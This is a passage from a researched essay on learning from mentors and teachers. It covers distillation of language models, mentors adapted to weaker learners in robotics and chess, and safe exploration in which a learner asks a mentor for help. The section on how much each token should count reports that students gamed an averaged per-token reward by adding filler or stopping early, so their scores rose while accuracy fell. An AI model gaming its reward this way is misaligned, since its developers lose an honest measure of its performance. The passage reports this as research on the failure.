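The best teacher depends on how much text the student gets. If the same student trains on only 4 billion tokens, the formula puts the best teacher at about 1.9. The student then reaches 2.53, compared with 2.79 without a teacher. Distillation helps much more with so little text, and the strongest of the four teachers in the table works best.

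Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. They conclude that the capacity gap depends on how well each model can learn, which size only partly determines. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) used students made by removing parts of their teachers, and proposed a rule based only on size, in which the best teacher is 2.5 times as large as the student. But in the two cases above, the best teachers according to the formula above are about 12 and 80 times as large.

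They also found that, given enough text, a student trained without a teacher does at least as well as one trained with a teacher. Distillation can be worth the computation if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, but not if the teacher has to be trained just to produce one student.

### Separating size from style

Busbridge and colleagues' experiments show that a capacity gap can arise even when the teacher's style is familiar to the student. Other experiments show that a teacher's style, or what it has learned, can matter independently of its size. In the comparison of long and short solutions, for example, both teachers had 32 billion parameters. However, that comparison cannot separate the effect of the solutions' length from the effect of the backtracking and checking they contain.

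Li, Zuo and colleagues looked for other causes in on-policy distillation. Their student was a 1.7-billion-parameter *base model*, which had learned to predict text but had no further training. Both teachers had 4 billion parameters and roughly equal test scores. The developers of one had given it general training to follow instructions. The researchers had made the other by training a base model on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The student learned more from the second teacher.

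Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how similar two models were by listing each model's most probable next tokens and calculating the share that appeared on both lists. At first, the student's overlap was higher with the more successful teacher. Its overlaps with the two teachers later converged, but the difference in performance remained. The researchers call the underlying similarity a shared "thinking pattern".

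A similar teacher did not always help, though. R1-Distill-1.5B, a student with 1.5 billion parameters, gained nothing from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model that had gone through the same training. It gained much more from a version of R1-Distill-7B given further reinforcement learning. Both teachers were the same size, so the student's limited size alone cannot explain why it failed to learn from the first. The student also learned from JustRL-1.5B, a version of itself given further reinforcement learning, and closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between them, although JustRL-1.5B scored slightly lower than R1-Distill-7B.

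The researchers then reversed the roles and made JustRL-1.5B the student. With its earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher, it lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student had before distillation. On-policy distillation evidently moved the student towards the teacher's way of solving problems, whether or not that was an improvement.

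The same research group's results appear to conflict with those in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper compared four teachers, using the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student. The teacher that performed best itself, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2 per cent on AIME 2025. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that was also trained with reinforcement learning.

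A likely reason for the difference is that the 4-billion-parameter teachers started from different kinds of model. Li, Zuo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, while Wang and colleagues appear to have applied it to an instruction-trained model. This would fit the idea that a shared thinking pattern matters, but the two groups also used different training problems, so the comparison is not conclusive.

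*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than one with 32 billion. Teachers from model families distant from the student's also often gave worse results. But weak teachers could fail with strong students too, and no simple rule based on size or family predicted the best pairing.

### When the teacher scores the student's mistakes

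A teacher that writes excellent solutions may still judge an unfamiliar, half-finished one poorly. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested this by letting a teacher take over from the student partway through a solution. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000.

This may be why longer answers did not always help in training. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its answers, then progressively closer to the beginning.

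Wang and colleagues measured the quality of a teacher's scores by taking the average reward per token in the student's correct answers and subtracting the average in its wrong ones. They call this difference *informativeness*. For the 4-billion-parameter teacher that failed, it was negative throughout, so the teacher's scores tended to favour wrong answers. For the teacher that produced the best student, it was negative at first and later became positive. A developer who chose a teacher using an early measurement could have rejected the best one. The student's early progress was also misleading, because the weaker teachers produced quick gains that soon levelled off.

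A teacher's poor scoring of answers cannot explain every failure. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how often a teacher gave the student's correct answers a higher average reward than its wrong ones. R1-Distill-7B did so 75 per cent of the time, yet the student learned nothing from it, while the student learned a great deal from JustRL-1.5B, which did so 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that the larger teacher's rewards for different tokens may pull the student in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, but they have not tested this.

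Training can also stall because the student hardly ever writes the tokens it needs to learn. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs across several models and tasks in which the loss stopped falling while the student was still very different from the teacher. The mathematics shows one way this can happen. A network calculates a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of token a is

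S(a) − T(a)

when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, and

S(a) × [log(S(a)/T(a)) − KL]

in on-policy distillation, where KL is the divergence of the student from the teacher at that position. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The slopes are −0.899 and −0.009, so matching pushes the student towards the token about a hundred times as hard. If training uses only the tokens that the student writes, it will also encounter this one only about once in every 1,000 visits.

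Li, Zuo and colleagues avoid this problem with a *cold start*, which trains the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation. A student that began with 200,000 of the teacher's solutions did better throughout than one that went straight to on-policy training. Some of its advantage may have come simply from the extra training, because the other student got no additional material in place of those solutions.

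A large difference between the models can make training unstable as well as slow. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) attributes this to the loss function. It compares a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's model family with a 30-billion-parameter teacher from another. The teachers differ in both family and size, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

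### How much each token should count

Most on-policy methods average the rewards over the tokens in an answer, and Wang and colleagues found that students could raise this average without improving their answers. For example, if ten tokens of faulty reasoning have a total reward of −5, the average is −0.5. Adding 90 filler tokens with a reward of zero raises it to −0.05, although the answer is still wrong. A student can also stop after a safe opening such as "We are given the problem", before the riskier reasoning begins. Both behaviours appeared in their experiments, and the average reward rose while accuracy fell.

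They limit extreme rewards by either capping them or compressing them on a logarithmic scale. They report that this prevented both problems and outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation on seven reasoning tests.

A developer can also restrict training to certain tokens. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a student only on tokens that were among the 16 most probable for both it and the teacher. These shared tokens carried 97 to 99 per cent of the probability, and training on them worked almost as well as training on all of the student's top 16. Training on one token sampled from the student's probabilities at each position worked about as well, but always using the student's most probable token worked worse.

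*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reinforces tokens that are more probable under the strong teacher than under a weak model, and suppresses tokens that are less probable. This could focus training on what makes the strong teacher better, rather than on habits that both models share.

*Compatibility Matters* (2026) instead chooses among several teachers at each token, based on each teacher's certainty and how much of its signal the student's internal features can represent. These criteria correspond roughly to confidence and feasibility, but neither measures competence. The paper acknowledges that the method may select a teacher that is confidently wrong.

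### Choosing a teacher by its fit

The most reliable way to choose a teacher is to train a student on each candidate's solutions and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) describes a score that takes less. It is based on the student's gradients, the changes that training on each teacher's solutions would make to the student. The score reflects both how varied a teacher's solutions are and how well they suit the student. On two sets of maths problems, it predicted the student's final accuracy better than the teacher's own performance did.

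A more direct test is whether the student can use part of the teacher's solution. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a *prefix recovery* test, in which the student sees the beginning of a correct solution and tries several times to finish it. The success rate measures how useful that solution is to that student. The test resembles looking for a bridge on the grid because it checks whether the learner can reach the goal from a point on the mentor's route.

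The test should compare how often the student solves a problem after seeing half the solution with how often it does so without help. If it succeeds 60 per cent of the time without help and 65 per cent with half the solution, the half it saw has added little. If the rates are 5 and 65 per cent, the student can finish the argument but cannot find its beginning, so it needs to learn how to begin. If they are 5 and 6 per cent, the second half is also too hard for it, and an easier solution may be more useful.

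### Telling copied style from acquired skill

In the early 2020s, developers often trained open models on the answers of proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved the students' style and their ability to follow instructions, but did little for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Evaluations by crowd workers often missed the difference. The paper concluded that a powerful base model was still a major competitive advantage. (The poor factual accuracy fits the tendency of models to assert what they do not know when they copy better-informed writers.)

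Later work on reasoning showed that students can learn more than style. In Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 40 per cent on AIME after training on long solutions, compared with 10 per cent after training on short ones. AIME is scored on correct answers, so a persuasive tone could not have raised these scores. But the student was already a capable model, as large as its teacher, and the tests covered only mathematics, so the results narrow the 2023 conclusion but do not overturn it.

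It is also unclear how much of the improvement is new ability. Wang and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Distilled students did much better than the original model with up to 64 attempts, but the original almost caught up when both had up to 1,024. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts and the distilled one in 20 per cent. The original has a 47 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and is almost certain to succeed in 1,024. In that case, distillation has usefully made an existing ability more reliable, but it has not taught the model to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

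This complicates Li, Zuo and colleagues' claim that a good teacher must offer new knowledge. Their best teachers had gained their advantage through reinforcement learning, which may mostly make solutions the model could already produce more likely. They did not compare the students at high values of k, so the students may only have learned to choose better among methods they could already use.

The student's wording is a poor guide to which of these has happened. Li, Yue and colleagues found that training changed the ranking of words such as "wait" and "But" more than the ranking of most other words. These words may begin a real check of the previous step or may only be filler. To find out, a developer could insert a mistake into a half-finished solution and see whether the student corrects it more often than before training. If the student only writes "wait" more often, it has copied the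 style of checking but not the skill. A student that passes may still have picked up other traits from its teacher that a reasoning test would not reveal.

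## Having the mentor adapt its demonstrations to the learner

Besides choosing a mentor that suits the learner, developers who are still training the mentor can make it change what it demonstrates. A mentor that is willing to help can also do this itself. When a mentor relies on facts its learner cannot infer, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) suggests teaching the learner a more robust response or giving it more sensors. Changing the mentor is a third remedy, and it can also help a learner that lacks an action or a skill. But the mentor may then stop doing the things that made it worth copying.

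### Meeting halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Paul Christiano proposes a game between a person, an AI learner and a classifier. The person and the learner each attempt a task, and the classifier guesses who made each attempt. The learner tries to pass as the person. The person must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass as the learner. Someone teaching the block-stacking robot, for example, would stack slowly.

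The game extends Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method of inverse reinforcement learning, as Christiano explains in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. Their classifier looks for a rule that separates the mentor from every policy the learner has tried so far. The learner then searches for a policy that the rule would classify as the mentor's. (If the classifier considered only the learner's latest policy, the two could cycle through the same rules and policies.) Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner can optimise any reward the classifier might produce as well as the mentor can, so the learner can always find a policy that passes as the mentor's. Christiano's addition is for learners that can't always find one.

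Christiano's example is a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then spends its effort trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways. In his version, the person looks at the rule and stops collecting stars. The next classifier has to find a different rule, perhaps one based on the score, and the learner can raise its score.

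For this to work, the person has to understand which parts of their behaviour distinguish them from the AI system. If the classifier is a simple linear rule, they could read this from its coefficients. With a more complex classifier, they would need explanations of its judgements or would have to experiment. They might also find it hard to move like an AI system, so Christiano suggests letting them direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X".

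### Why the lesson stops at shared abilities

This game can teach the learner what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. Suppose the game ends with the learner still failing at the task. The person always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that the classifier can tell success from failure, so it can tell the two players apart. The classifier attributes each successful way of doing the task to either the person or the learner. The learner can't use any of the ways attributed to the person, or it would pass as the person. The person can't use any of the ways attributed to the learner either. The task is therefore outside the intersection, even if each player could do it separately. In Christiano's example, the person can only walk and the learner can only crawl, so their intersection includes no way of moving.

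The same is true of the grid with mismatched moves. The mentor and the learner share only the north and south moves, so a classifier that is given every step can identify either agent as soon as that agent makes progress towards a goal in the east. If the classifier is given only the end point of each run, it can't distinguish the two when both reach the goal.

If the classifier is also given the number of moves in a run, the mentor has to stretch its 18-move route to match the learner's 27. Ignoring noise, it cannot add the nine extra moves through detours alone, because any detour adds an even number. It would have to waste a move by walking into the edge of the grid. What the mentor can teach therefore depends on the classifier's inputs, and the designer has to decide which differences matter, just as when choosing between copying actions, effects and goals.

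Christiano values the scheme mainly for safety. Neither AI system tries to bring about any result in the world, because both are only playing a guessing game, and the person makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. He thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. The essays report no experiments, but he points out that researchers already adapt to their systems informally by choosing tasks and methods the systems can imitate.

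### Penalising the mentor for being hard to copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, built a related idea into the training of a mentor that has more information than its learner. They start from a known limit on how far an imitator can fall short of its mentor:

J(π_m) − J(π_l) ≤ 2√2 r_max √ε / (1 − γ)²

Here J is the expected total reward, π_m and π_l are the mentor's and the learner's policies, r_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and ε is an upper bound on the average KL divergence between the policies in the states the mentor visits. The limit is too loose to predict performance. With γ at 0.99, it says something useful only if ε is below about 0.00005 nats. But it suggests reducing the divergence, and the designer can do that by changing the mentor. The mentor's new objective is

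E[r(s, a) − λ KL(π_m(s), π_l(s))]

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

This can make the mentor gather information it doesn't need. In the example of the two doors, using the lamp carries a penalty of 0.1. Under the new objective, opening a door in the dark carries a penalty of λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ, because the learner gives each door a probability of one half. Using the lamp has the smaller penalty if λ is above about 0.14 and the learner has come to expect the mentor to use it.

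The learner can come to use the lamp by copying the mentor, even if it does not favour the lamp at first and receives no reward of its own. Suppose λ is 1, the learner initially chooses among the lamp and the two doors with equal probability, and it already knows what to do once the lamp is on. The mentor's best policy is then to use the lamp 44 per cent of the time. Once the learner has copied that, the mentor's best policy is to use it 56 per cent of the time, and further rounds bring both closer to using it every time.

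Under this objective, a penalty in the mentor's reward steers it away from states where the learner would act differently, and a separate gradient pulls its actions towards the learner's in the states it visits. Calculating the learner's response at every step would require simulating a camera image each time, so Messikommer and colleagues train another network to predict that response from the mentor's information. In one task, they generated images in only 128 of 4,096 parallel simulations. The mentor and the learner also share the final layer of their networks, which turns internal features into actions.

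The first experiment used a grid with a maze in the middle, where only the mentor could tell the safe path from lava. A mentor trained normally went through the maze, and its learners failed. The mentor trained with the penalty went round the outside, and its learner reached the goal in every test. The reward settings help to explain the detour. Each new cell on the path earned the mentor 0.5 points, and the penalty was 1.9 times the KL divergence. If the mentor was certain of its move and the learner gave that move a probability below 77 per cent, the penalty exceeded the reward for a new cell.

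The other tests were also in simulation. In one, a drone had to avoid pillars using a camera, while its mentor had exact distances. In the other, a robot arm had to open a drawer using a camera whose view the arm could block. The table shows the learner's success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the drone and five for the arm.

| Method | Drone | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5 | 16 |
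| DAgger | 8 | 34 |
| Best of three other methods | 35 | 63 |
| Shared layer, mentor not adapted | 38 | 61 |
| Shared layer, mentor adapted | 46 | 88 |

(The paper's text gives different figures for the arm, including 77 per cent for the learner with the adapted mentor.)

Most of the drone's improvement over DAgger came without adapting the mentor. Adaptation added only eight points, which is within the variation between training runs. But it clearly changed how the drone flew. The average angle between the camera's direction and the direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, so the learner could see more of the pillars ahead. The gain of 27 points is more convincing on the drawer task, where the adapted mentors kept the handle in view, for example by reaching for it from above.

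With only the penalty in the reward, the arm succeeded 47 per cent of the time, less often than with an unadapted mentor, although the results varied widely between runs. With only the separate gradient, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Every drone mentor succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, far more often than even the best drone learner.

### Chess engines for weaker partners

A mentor can also adapt to a learner that sees everything but plays badly. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess engines to share a game with a much weaker partner. They judged the engines by whether the weaker player could take over at any point and still do well.

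In one of their games, a coin toss before each move decides whether a team's strong or weak player makes it. Suppose a strong engine could sacrifice its queen and then win with five precise moves. If the weak partner has a 50 per cent chance of playing each of those moves and finds the right one 60 per cent of the time, the team has an 80 per cent chance of getting each move right and a 33 per cent chance of getting all five right. A quieter move that gave the team a 70 per cent chance of winning would be better, although it would be a mistake for the engine playing alone.

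The weak partner was Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players, at around the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Hamade and colleagues tried three designs for the strong partner. The first searched ahead using only Maia's judgements. The second simulated the next two moves for every possible result of the coin tosses. The third was a version of Leela trained further in mixed teams.

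The design that simulated the tosses took 66.5 per cent of the points against Leela's team, counting a draw as half a point, but only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. In a second game, the strong partner chose the type of piece and Maia chose the move. The engine that relied on Maia's judgements did best in that game, with about 60 per cent, although it scored only 0.5 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess. Weakness alone did not make an engine a good partner, since Maia playing without a strong partner took only 40 per cent against Leela's team in the second game.

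Only part of this success would be useful in a mentor. The best engine in the coin-toss game helped its partner play better, but it also set traps for the weak player on the other team. The version of Leela with further training gave its partner no more immediate help than ordinary Leela did. In the second game, the most successful engine caused its partner to choose slightly worse moves and gained by leading the opponents into errors. None of the weak partners learned anything during the games, so the results show how a mentor can make its positions easier to play, but not whether a learner would improve by playing them.

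The adaptation was also fairly specific to Maia. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with models of 23 individual players, the best coin-toss engine still won significantly more than half the points with 18 of them, but its median score fell to 53.3 per cent. The further-trained Leela failed with Stockfish, a conventional engine weakened to Maia's level but with a different style of play. A mentor that has information only about its learner's strength may therefore adapt in the wrong way. All the partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with people for later.

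### Choosing what to teach from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and some of its plans are unfamiliar to the best human players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for plans that such players could learn. They selected which of AlphaZero's decisions to show the players, without changing how it played.

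They represent a concept as a vector v in the space of the network's internal activations. From a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same depth in a preferred and an inferior line, the method looks for

the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and making it small leaves most of them at zero. The inequality requires the concept to be more strongly present in the line AlphaZero prefers. A vector of zeros would solve the problem as printed, so the working version presumably requires some minimum difference. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also compare the preferred line with alternatives that branch off later, which makes v less likely to mix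 several ideas.

The researchers then filtered the list in two ways. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught, by showing examples of it to another AI system that didn't know it and measuring whether that system got better at such positions. Second, they checked that the concept was new, meaning that it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. For each remaining concept, they found positions in which the best plan depends on it. In one, most players would keep attacking the black king by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes longer but is the only way to keep its advantage.

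Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others like them, and then took a second test. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, but describe the study as preliminary and small.

Luck could explain much of an individual player's improvement. Judging by the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), three of the players attempted 12 positions in each test and the fourth attempted 16. If a player's chance of solving each position stayed at 40 per cent, the scores in two 12-position tests would typically differ by about 20 percentage points. All four players were less likely to improve by luck alone, with a probability below one in 16 if the tests were equally hard. But the preprint describes no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so familiarity with this kind of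 puzzle could account for some of the gain. The tests also measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, so higher scores may not lead to more wins. We also can't infer much about what an ordinary player could learn from the results of four world champions.

### What adaptation leaves out, and when stages help

Adapting to the learner made some of these mentors less capable, but not all of them. The drone's mentor learned an extra skill, pointing the camera where it was going, and still avoided the pillars. The drawer-opening mentor earned more reward than an unadapted one, perhaps because it learned to grasp the handle at the first attempt. The maze mentor dropped the skill that set it apart, so its learner will never see anyone cross the maze. If an engineer later adds a sensor that detects lava, the demonstrations won't help the learner use it. Similarly, a learner that perfectly copied the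 chess engine that scored 0.5 per cent against Leela would have copied a weak player. Selecting from AlphaZero's play avoids this problem because every move the grandmasters saw was one that AlphaZero would make. But the filters remove anything that the other AI system could not learn, which may include some of AlphaZero's best ideas.

A designer can avoid a permanent loss by having the mentor adapt less as the learner improves. A learner that finds each of the five moves after a queen sacrifice 60 per cent of the time will complete the sequence in only 8 per cent of attempts, and may conclude that the sacrifice is bad. The mentor could start with positions one move from checkmate, then two, and so on. Once the learner finds each of the last four moves 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the sequence in 49 per cent of attempts, even if it still finds the first move only 60 per cent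 of the time. It is then strong enough to learn from the sacrifice itself, and the mentor has not had to give the sacrifice up.

This works because practice can raise the learner's limit. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaZero's ideas may lie in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, between what a learner can do alone and what it can do with help. Arbital's essay also requires further stages, because the game itself teaches only shared abilities and the learner may be capable of more. Christiano calls the process "bootstrapping" and is unsure how often it would succeed.

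Training in stages cannot remove a limit set by the learner's body or sensors. If the designer gradually reduced λ in the lamp example, the mentor would go back to opening doors in the dark once λ fell below 0.14, and a learner that kept copying it would go back to guessing. Training for such a learner has to end with the adapted demonstration unless the designer also changes its body or sensors.

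## Exploring with a mentor when some mistakes cannot be undone

A chess learner that tries a queen sacrifice and misses the follow-up loses only one game, but a surgical robot may not get a second attempt. In Price and Boutilier's search for bridges, the learner moves at random around each gap, which is safe only if errors can be undone. When an error cannot be undone, the learner needs another way to find out which actions are safe.

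### Why trying every action fails

Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best possible policy or the mentor's. The usual aim is *sublinear* regret, which means the average loss per step falls towards zero as the number of steps grows.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which no learner can be sure of doing well. One of two actions always earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. A learner that doesn't know which action is which can find out only by risking the trap. Whatever rule it follows, it will do badly either in this environment or in one with the actions swapped.

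Most guarantees depend on the assumption that the learner can always recover from its mistakes, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Algorithms designed for these conditions often explore at random, and Kosoy points out that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose a learner picks a random action 1 per cent of the time, and one of its four actions in some state leads to a trap. Even if it never chooses that action deliberately, it has a 92 per cent chance of entering the trap within 1,000 visits to that state.

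A learner with a mentor can avoid a fatal action without ever trying it. In the example, the learner has to see the mentor's choice only once and never needs to find out what the other action does. The simplest general rule would be to take only actions that the mentor has taken in the same state, but Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the same state hardly ever occurs twice in a complex environment. The learner therefore needs some way to generalize from what it has seen to new states, and a rule for when to ask the mentor instead.

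### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's learner can *delegate* a step, which lets the mentor choose the action. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's habits, and one of them must be true. The mentor can perform badly as long as it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has more than some minimum probability, ε, of taking the best action.

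The learner regularly draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates to the mentor if not. An action that passes this check must be safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Each delegation yields a minimum amount of information on average, and identifying the true hypothesis among N equally likely ones takes only ln N nats, so the learner won't need to delegate forever. The learner also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, which reduces delegation but leaves a small chance of dropping the true one and entering a trap.

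Let H be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter to the learner. The learner's total regret compared with the best possible policy grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates to the mentor grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). The learner can therefore outperform its mentor. It has no measure of similarity between states, so it can apply a lesson from one state to another only if its hypotheses connect the two.

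### Preparing for the worst

Cohen and Hutter allow infinitely many models of the world, including ones in which the next observation depends on the whole history. Their learner selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

Such a learner avoids anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it good actions. At each step, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates the value of following the mentor under these models. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero, and that the learner's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's.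 They don't say how quickly either happens, so we can't tell from their result how many times the learner would defer on a particular task.

Their safety result covers any event E that has not happened yet and that the models are rich enough to detect. The probability that the learner never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the initial probability of a "doom" model. This model matches the true world until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over it. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore keeps it in the set. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner chooses another plan or defers. The designer does not have to know what E is.

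The pessimism required can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period of mentor-led actions would help by raising the probability of the true model. The full calculation is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. For similar situations, the learner can rely on whatever pattern all the models in its set share. It need not copy the mentor exactly. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, the learner comes to prefer the larger one.

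### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace beliefs about the world with a measure of distance between situations. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is the product of these probabilities over the T steps.

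Sublinear regret is not enough when some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose the learner's extra risk per step is 1/√T, which goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. For 10,000 steps, the risk is 1 per cent per step, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the learner's total shortfall from the mentor, not just the average, to go to zero as T increases.

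They assume *local generalisation*, which limits the harm from using the mentor's action for a similar situation s′ in situation s:

|μ(s, π_m(s)) − μ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here π_m is the mentor's policy, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L is a constant. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably also reasonable for a similar spot of 3.1 millimetres.

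This assumption alone does not make safe learning possible. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use what it learns in one section to choose in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, an L of 1 and situations numbered from 0 to 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks only 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is never in danger. Plaut and colleagues conclude that, in general, a learner must either keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe.

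The learner can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. If it is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated on a few points. (A stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, removes this second requirement.)

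The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses the weights to propose an action. It asks the mentor at random times to update the weights, which keep mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it also checks the proposed action against the nearest recorded situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the learner asks again and does what the mentor would do.

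Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to tasks in which actions affect later states and nobody resets the learner. They prove that the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than T. The learner never uses rewards, so unlike in the other two methods, it has no way to discover a better policy than the mentor's.

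The table shows how the number of questions grows when a task becomes 10,000 times longer, ignoring constants and logarithms. For Kosoy's method, this means H becomes 10,000 times larger. The number of dimensions, n, is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation.

| Method | Growth in questions |
|---|---|
| Kosoy | 10 times |
| Cohen and Hutter | Slower than the task, but no known rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024, n = 1 | 2,200 times |
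| Plaut and colleagues, 2024, n = 10 | 8,000 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025, n = 1 | 1,000 times |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025, n = 10 | 6,600 times |

Kosoy's figure is the lowest, but it depends on a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Under the 2025 bound, halving the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor requires a task about four million times as long when there are ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs perfect measurements of distance, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still unsolved.

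Trinh, Plaut and two colleagues also tested whether asking for help when uncertain would stop learners from pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions. This mostly worked, but the methods had "substantial weaknesses", according to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

### A light mentor on the ice

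All these guarantees assume that what is safe for the mentor is safe for the learner. Suppose a mentor who weighs 50 kilograms has crossed a frozen lake 200 times and never fallen in, and the learner weighs 90 kilograms. If the crossings are independent, the ice stays the same, and the mentor's risk of falling in is p per crossing, the probability of this record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is below 5 per cent when p exceeds 1.49 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the mentor's own risk is therefore at most about 1.5 per cent per crossing.

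A mentor's record of crossing ice safely does not show whether a heavier learner can cross it. If the ice can hold 80 kilograms, the mentor will always get across and the learner never will. If it can hold 200 kilograms, both will always get across. The mentor's record would be the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use it to work out how much the ice can hold.

The record does rule out ice too weak for the mentor, but how likely the learner should think it is that the ice will hold its own weight depends on its earlier beliefs. Suppose it thought the ice's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 kilograms. Learning that the ice holds 50 kilograms raises the chance that it holds 90 from 10 to 20 per cent. If the learner had instead assumed a range of 0 to 200 kilograms, the chance would rise from 55 to 73 per cent. Further crossings by the mentor would not show which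 range was right.

### Which step breaks

Kosoy excludes this problem by having the mentor act on the learner's behalf, with the same effect as if the learner had chosen the action, and Cohen and Hutter do the same. This fits a backup driver well, because the car's weight and brakes stay the same whoever is driving, but it doesn't fit a mentor who walks across the ice and leaves the learner to follow.

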